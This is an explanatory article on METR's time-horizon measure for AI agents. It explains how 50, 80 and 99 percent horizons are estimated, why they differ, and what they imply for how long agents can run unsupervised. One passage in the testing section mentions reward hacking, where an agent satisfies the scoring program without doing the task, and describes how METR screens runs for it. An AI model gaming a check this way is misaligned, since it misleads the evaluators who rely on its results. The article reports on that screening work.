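# Fifty-percent and high-reliability time horizons as guides to how long AI agents can run unsupervised

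## What a time horizon measures

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can do, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the main series of results. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the companies whose models it tests. Researchers, investors and the AI companies follow METR's chart of these results closely.

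The systems on the chart are agents. An agent is a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action to it, so that it can work through a task in many steps unsupervised. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide when to check its work. A checkpoint is a point at which a person inspects the work and can correct or stop it before it continues, and the unsupervised span is the stretch of work between two checkpoints. If METR reports that an agent has a horizon of many hours, how long can its user leave it unsupervised?

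According to METR, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works or can act autonomously. METR explains this in the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart. A better estimate of how long an agent can run unsupervised has to start from how METR calculates the horizon.

### From tasks to a number

METR begins with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks, a suite that METR now calls TH1.0. The suite has 97 varied software tasks from a set called HCAST, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours; seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours; and 66 single steps of a few seconds each, which the researchers wrote so that they could also measure very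 weak early models. In a three-second task, the agent picks out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the agent must rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

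Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, they state what counts as success, and a program can check the result. Each is also a single piece of work. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could take one problem each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. An agent given a long queue of small jobs may therefore run all night without doing a single task longer than twenty minutes, and the time horizon applies to each job separately.

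Next, METR works out how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They know the field but are new to the project, so METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. The human task time is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, most often for long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, as TH1.1, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours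 or more from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only five of those 31.

To test an agent, METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and remove spurious failures. It then starts six independent runs of each task in the main suite (Kwa and colleagues made about eight), and in each run the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a threshold to represent human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, this is the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. An agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for this both automatically and by hand, and human reviewers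 decide the doubtful cases.

The last step turns this mass of successes and failures into one figure. METR fits a success curve, an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's probability of success against the logarithm of human task time, and reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. The length at which it passes through 80 percent is the 80 percent horizon. An invented agent with seven invented tasks shows how this goes:

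| Task | Human task time | Successes in six runs | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a configuration file | 15 minutes | 6 | 100% | 87% |
| Extract errors from a log | 30 minutes | 3 | 50% | 78% |
| Convert a data set | 1 hour | 5 | 83% | 65% |
| Add a feature to a small tool | 2 hours | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Debug a training program | 4 hours | 1 | 17% | 35% |
| Speed up a simulation | 8 hours | 3 | 50% | 22% |
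| Rebuild a data pipeline | 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 13% |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50 percent at two hours and 80 percent at about 27 minutes, so those are the agent's two horizons. (METR's own fit is more refined. For instance, it gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.) The agent's results on individual tasks can be far from the curve. It succeeds half the time on a task only three minutes longer than its 80 percent horizon, and also half the time on one that takes a person all day.

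Real results are uneven in the same way. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose horizon was then measured at two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's chance of success on a particular task can therefore be far from 50 percent, even when the task's length matches the agent's 50 percent horizon. Much of the uncertainty is about which kind of task the agent has been given, so a user who knows from experience that the agent can do a particular job has information that the horizon leaves out.

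### The latest figures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026. It reports measurements of public models and presents a new generation of tasks, TH2. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Time horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the longest at about one human work week, for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

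That figure deserves some caution. Faisal takes it from another outlet, The Information; "about a work week" is a round number, and "can finish" leaves out the probability of success. If the figure follows the convention of the series, it is a 50 percent horizon of around 40 working hours. The 80 percent horizon would be much lower. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, and the same ratio would turn 40 hours into between seven and ten. This is a rough estimate based on 2025 models, not a measurement.

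METR had needed new tasks for some time. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. To locate the point where an agent's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, and few tasks remained that the best agents failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's central figure was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

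Older values show how the series reached this point. All those in the table are 50 percent horizons on the TH1.1 suite.

| Model | Release | Horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
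| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |

The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 release and are probably somewhat high for the newer models. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that restrains extreme parameter values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Changing the set of tasks can shift the estimates more. Moving from the TH1.0 suite to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, from 2 hours 18 minutes, and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

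The measured growth rate also depends on the period covered. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days (about seven months) from 2019 to 2025. On TH1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not clear evidence of a slowdown from 89 days, because the tasks have changed along with the models. At any of these rates, horizons grow several-fold within two years, so a figure from last winter is a poor guide to an agent released this autumn.

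### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues said they trusted the trend more than the individual values for this reason, and a later reanalysis supports them. METR's method treats human completion times as exact, even when they are based on a few attempts or a guess. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

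The individual horizons were less robust. Their intervals widened by 14 percent, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. If so, the times for those tasks are too short, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

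Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer human times add almost no difficulty. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance for an AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours. On Lee's figures, the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That rise fell mostly within the range where difficulty barely increases, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years. Outside that range, Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which gives some support to estimates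 of horizons of several hours.

Forecasters can tolerate most of these errors because they need the doubling time. Someone deciding when to check on an agent needs that agent's current horizon, and an error of a factor of two can mean checking after eight hours instead of four.

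## Why the 80 percent horizon is so much shorter

At its 50 percent horizon, an agent fails half its tasks, and few users would accept that failure rate in work they do not check. If they want it to succeed 80 percent of the time, they have to give it much shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### The slope of the success curve

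METR's success curve has two parameters: the 50 percent horizon, h, and the slope, β (beta), which sets how fast success falls with length. For a task that takes a skilled person a time t, the predicted probability of success is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve, because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so S is one half whatever the slope. To find the horizon at another probability p, set S(t) equal to p and rearrange. The odds against success, (1 − p)/p, must equal (t/h)^β, which gives

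tₚ = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At an 80 percent success rate, the odds against success are 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The 80 percent horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

A lower β means a shallower curve. The table compares two invented agents that both have a 50 percent horizon of two hours.

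| Human task time | Success rate with β = 1 | Success rate with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 87% |
| 15 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 22% |

The agent with the shallow slope does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Its 80 percent horizon is 12 minutes, while the other agent's is 30. A chart of 50 percent horizons would show the two agents as equal.

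A shallow slope means that a task's length only weakly predicts whether the agent will succeed. The slope can be shallow even if the agent isn't erratic, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, as GPT-5's uneven results near its horizon showed. The more difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, the more short tasks the agent fails and the more long ones it completes, which flattens the curve.

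The formula describes these results but doesn't explain them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". In the same paper, a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of a similar size.

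### The measured gaps

METR's figures show how far apart the two horizons have been. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on LessWrong, gives METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The 80 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions. Barry describes an adjusted estimate of 1 hour 16 minutes as 9 percent above the standard one, so the standard estimate is about 70 minutes.

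| Model | Suite and date of figures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released 2019 to 2025 | TH1.0, 2025 | various | various | 4 to 6 | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | TH1.0, August 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | tdo |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | METR |
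| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | about 10 | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1, May 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | METR |

The two horizons can show very different amounts of progress for the same release. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, on the same suite of tasks, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon rose by only two minutes. Over the next few months the 80 percent horizon rose to 70 minutes and then to three hours, although part of that increase may come from the change of suite when METR moved to TH1.1. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models at that point, so comparisons within one suite are safer.

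There is little evidence that the gap widened around the end of 2025, though the table might suggest it did. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum comment on the Opus 4.5 result, gave revised estimates of that model's two horizons. The revised 50 percent horizon was at about the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's confidence interval, and the revised 80 percent horizon was at about the 60th percentile of its own interval. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

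METR's regularization mistake also exaggerated the gap. The faulty procedure penalized steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. For strong models, this lengthened the 50 percent horizon and shortened the 80 percent one. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. The correction in March lowered the ratio to about 10. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction, so its ratio is probably too high as well.

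### How the analysis moves the figure

Even with the mistake fixed, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten an agent's whole curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a minute or less, but agents occasionally fail them, and the fitting procedure penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. If an agent succeeds at only 90 percent of the tasks for which a steep curve predicts 99.9 percent success, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, and the 50 and 80 percent horizons move apart.

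Barry tested how much this matters by altering the results of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the procedure could fit a much steeper curve through the rest of the data. So an agent's 12-hour horizon can depend partly on its mistakes in short tasks.

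Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If a task really takes a person four hours, but METR lists it at 30 minutes because its only timing came from an unusually quick attempt, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

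Barry estimated the effect with SIMEX, a technique that adds more noise to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to a data set with no noise. This cut the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36 percent and raised its 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. The extrapolation is shaky, because when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. Barry's overall guess is that the 80 percent horizon should be corrected upwards by about 20 percent, with anything from zero to 50 percent possible.

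*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, finds that the effect of errors in the listed task times depends on the kind of error. If the listed times scatter randomly around the true ones, the fitted value of 1/β is too high, by 5.8 and 10.9 percent in the paper's examples. If the true times instead scatter around the listed ones, as could happen when researchers give different tasks the same round figure, 1/β does not change. For an agent with a fitted slope of 0.6, correcting a 10.9 percent overestimate of 1/β would reduce the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon from ten to about eight.

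METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent. Barry also tried a single slope for all agents, and tested each method by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The single slope predicted best of all the methods tested. Drew Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. These results suggest that METR has too few tasks to estimate each agent's slope well and that much of the variation in the measured ratios is noise, though they don't prove that all agents have the same slope.

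The choices give noticeably different results for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Standard fit, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | 5 |
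| Standard fit, without the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | 8 |
| Standard fit, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h | about 4 |

Every alternative in the table narrows the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. The last row is an experiment with altered data, so it should not count as an estimate, but the shared slope has good predictive support. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore probably closer to five or six than to ten. This supports the rough conversion of GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours into an 80 percent horizon of seven to ten hours, rather than the four hours that a ratio of ten would give.

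The choice of tasks affects the horizons at least as much as the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks lowered both horizons of Opus 4.6, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench's public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and Barry suspects the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result. METR's confidence intervals, which account for the selection of tasks, often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

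Some 80 percent horizons also fall between about two and 30 human minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. An agent's success rate barely changes over this range, so a small error in the rate can move the 80 percent horizon by many minutes. An agent that succeeds at roughly 80 percent of tasks throughout the range could get an 80 percent horizon of five minutes or of 25, with almost no difference in ability. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, are near the top of this range. The problem shrinks as agents improve. The latest 80 percent horizons are well above 30 minutes, and for the strongest systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's.

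### Typical tasks and the average over tasks

Jonas Moss raised a more basic problem in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, whose title also calls the 80 percent horizons "an order of magnitude off". An 80 percent horizon can mean the task length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success rate over all tasks is 80 percent. Switching between these definitions changes the horizon by about a factor of ten.

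Suppose ten tasks each take a person 30 minutes, and an agent always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. It succeeds every time on the typical task, so 30 minutes is within its 80 percent horizon for typical tasks. But its average success rate over the ten is 70 percent, so 30 minutes is beyond its 80 percent horizon for average success. The two definitions give similar horizons near 50 percent, where unusually hard and unusually easy tasks roughly cancel out, but differ at 80 percent, because a small group of tasks that the agent cannot do is enough to keep the average below 80 percent.

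The average is the relevant figure for someone who gives an agent a new task without knowing how hard the agent will find it. Nguyen and Fithian calculate their success curves by averaging over the possible difficulty of a new task from an unfamiliar family. A user who has watched the agent do the same sort of job many times may already know whether that job is one of the seven or one of the three.

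### The case for and against 50 percent

The 80 percent horizon may be closer to what users need, but METR, which publishes both, puts the 50 percent one in its headline because its main interest is in how fast AI systems are improving. The choice of level has mattered little for measuring that. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons doubled every 204 days and 50 percent horizons every 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error. This is consistent with the formula. If the slope stays roughly constant from one model to the next, so does the ratio between the horizons, and both grow at about the same rate.

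The 50 percent level also has a precedent in item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests and which places a person's ability at the difficulty where they have an even chance of success. The 50 percent horizon is less sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve than the 80 percent horizon. When Barry fitted reasonable alternative curves for recent models, the 50 percent horizon fell by up to 35 percent, while the 80 percent horizon rose by up to 100 percent. To measure horizons at still higher levels, such as 99 percent, METR would need many more short tasks.

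This advantage has weakened as agents have improved, because the older suites have few tasks near the 50 percent horizon of the best agents. For that reason Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR. In January she had forecast that the best 50 percent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. There are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than an 80 percent horizon of one to three hours, though its exact value depends more on the curve than the 50 percent horizon does.

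Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50 percent level in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). He was responding to alarm over the result for Claude Mythos Preview, which some commentators said had "broken" METR's chart. He pointed out that the model had become too capable for the tasks to measure only at an arbitrary 50 percent success rate. The same suite still had plenty of room to measure it at 80 percent, and more at 95 percent. Marcus considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and argues that a chart based on only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance".

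Marcus is right that the 80 percent horizon is much lower. Mythos Preview's was about three hours, well within the range METR can measure, while its 50 percent horizon of "at least 16 hours" was at the edge of that range. The 50 percent figure alone doesn't show that the model would succeed at four in five three-hour tasks, because that also depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. But the 50 percent horizon still provides information about reliability. Marcus says the 80 percent chart has the same general shape at a much lower level, and if that continues, a rise in one horizon is good evidence of a rise in the other.

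If the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon needs about 2.3 doublings to reach the current 50 percent horizon. That takes about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, and a little over eight months if they double every 3.6. Results on TH1.1 roughly fit the shorter delay. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. Nine months later, METR added Mythos Preview to the chart with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

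METR's critics and admirers sometimes read too much into the similar doubling times, which are averages over six years and come from models released up to early 2025. The jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shows that the two horizons can diverge for months at a time, whether through noise or a real change in slope. The doubling times also don't show what happens at 95 or 99 percent, where, as Marcus says, no data show that the curves will keep rising.

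Some organisations use the 80 percent horizon instead. They include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. An 80 percent success rate is closer to what someone might accept in practice, and the strongest agents' 80 percent horizons have stayed within the range of METR's tasks for longer than their 50 percent horizons. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), also uses 80 percent when he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI.

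Requiring a higher success rate does not make the tasks more realistic. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin accepts that the 80 percent chart shows a similar rate of improvement at a much lower level, but he warns against reading too much into it as well. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of METR's one-hour tasks may do much worse on an hour of someone's actual work.

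## Estimating the 99 percent horizon

At its 80 percent horizon, an agent still fails one task in five, which is too many for tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. According to a note on the limits of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026), some of these tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. A 99 percent horizon would show how long such tasks could be, but nobody has reliably measured one. Extrapolating from the 50 and 80 percent horizons can give estimates for a single agent that differ by a factor of nearly 90.

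### Why METR does not report one

In its FAQ, METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method would change the estimate much more than at 50 percent.

To see why the number of tasks matters, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent succeeds at 99 percent of ten-minute tasks or only 97 percent. In 100 tasks, that is a difference between one failure and three on average, which luck can easily hide. The table shows how often an evaluator would be wrong if they set a limit on failures and accepted any agent that stayed within it.

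| Different tasks in the test | Failures allowed | Chance that a 97% agent passes | Chance that a 99% agent does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 19% | 26% |
| 300 | 5 | 11% | 8% |
| 500 | 8 | 4% | 7% |

METR's note estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The whole TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks.

An evaluator learns much less from running 50 tasks six times each than from running 300 tasks once each, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, with the success rates that a fitted curve predicts, this would happen only about 60 percent of the time.

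The tasks have to be diverse because a 99 percent success rate leaves almost no room for failure, even on unusually hard tasks. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks that take people equally long. A task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor was about 23, and in Moss's model roughly one task in 44 is harder than that. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of randomly chosen tasks must solve many of even these. A small test may contain none of them, which would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

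Faulty tasks cause the opposite error. Suppose one task in 100 is broken, so that the scoring program rejects even a correct solution. A flawless agent then scores 99 percent, and an agent that solves 99 percent of the working tasks scores about 98. An evaluator who knew the fault rate could correct for it, but one who believed it was 2 percent would conclude that the second agent was flawless. If 2 percent of the tasks really were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and every model's measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

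The human times would also have to be better. METR has no valid human timing for 29 percent of the current tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example of how wrong such estimates can be. METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

### Constant hazard and the Weibull curve

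The formula for METR's success curve gives a 99 percent horizon, but the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent gets better at tasks that it solves only a fifth of the time, the fitted curve can become shallower and its 80 percent horizon can fall. METR's note describes the 80 percent horizon as "kind of an afterthought" for this study. The 99 percent horizon is much further from most of the data, and other curves that fit the results about equally well give different values for it.

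Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest alternative in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Ord measures these minutes in human task time, not in the time the agent spends working. A constant hazard would arise if a task were a long chain of small steps, each with the same chance of ruining the whole. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Like a radioactive substance, the agent has a half-life, which is its 50 percent horizon, h:

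S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting S(t) equal to p and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate:

tₚ = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80 percent, the fraction is 0.223/0.693, or about a third. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three tasks in a row has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 chance of completing all three, which is close to one half. The table shows Ord's other ratios and how long each horizon would take to reach the length of today's 50 percent horizon if horizons doubled every seven months.

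| Success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | about 6 years |

When Ord wrote this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent. The ratio of one quarter was close enough, given the noise in the data, to the third that the exponential curve predicts. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic one, with one fewer parameter. Later models have had lower ratios, some near a tenth.

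Gus Hamilton (2026) then tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in a blog post called *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. It is a standard choice in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and κ (kappa) sets its shape. If κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is less than 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, although an agent may not become less likely to fail as it works through any one task. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people in METR's data. Every value was below 1, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

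The Weibull has not clearly outperformed METR's logistic curve, though. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. When METR tested predictions on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard method.

### Three answers for one agent

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes, which are close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

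If the hazard is constant, the 99 percent horizon can be calculated from the 50 percent horizon alone. For a 50 percent horizon of 720 minutes, it is 720 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 720 × 0.0145, which is about 10 minutes.

The logistic curve can pass through both points. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is 720/70, or 10.3, which equals 4^(1/β). Therefore, 1/β is ln(10.3)/ln(4), or 1.68. At 99 percent success, the odds of failure are 1 to 99, so the 99 percent horizon is 720 × (1/99)^1.68, which is 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds.

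A Weibull curve can also pass through both horizons. At the 50 percent horizon, (720/s)^κ must equal −ln(0.5), or 0.693, and at the 80 percent horizon, (70/s)^κ must equal −ln(0.8), or 0.223. Dividing the first equation by the second removes s and leaves 10.3^κ = 3.11, so κ is 0.486 and 1/κ is 2.06. The ratio of −ln(0.99) to −ln(0.5) is 0.0145, so the 99 percent horizon is 720 × 0.0145^2.06 minutes, which is about 7 seconds.

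| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 70 min | 70 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 18 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 19 s | 7 s |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 0.4 s | 0.06 s |

The curves separate because each requires a different reduction in task length to make failure ten times rarer. With a constant hazard, the task must be about ten times shorter. In this example, it must be about 48 times shorter on the logistic curve and 114 times shorter on the Weibull.

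Ten minutes is the least credible of the three estimates of the 99 percent horizon. The constant-hazard curve that produces it also predicts an 80 percent horizon of almost four hours, but the agent's measured 80 percent horizon is 70 minutes. A constant-hazard curve based on that measurement gives a 99 percent horizon of about three minutes.

The figures of a few seconds are doubtful too, because they depend on a tenfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons that is probably too wide. When METR gave all models the same slope, it estimated these horizons for Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. From these, the logistic curve gives a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes and the Weibull about one minute. The Weibull's κ is then 0.69, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models, while the 0.486 from the tenfold gap is below it. A minute or two is therefore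 a better guess for this agent than seven seconds, but it is still a guess, because METR had too few tasks to measure a 99 percent success rate.

The two curves also look more alike when drawn through the same two points than when each is fitted to all of an agent's results. Hamilton found that the two fits gave nearly equal horizons for success rates between 20 and 80 percent, but that at the extreme the Weibull horizons were ten and then a hundred times shorter. Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 for the 99 percent horizon. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another, to tell the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000.

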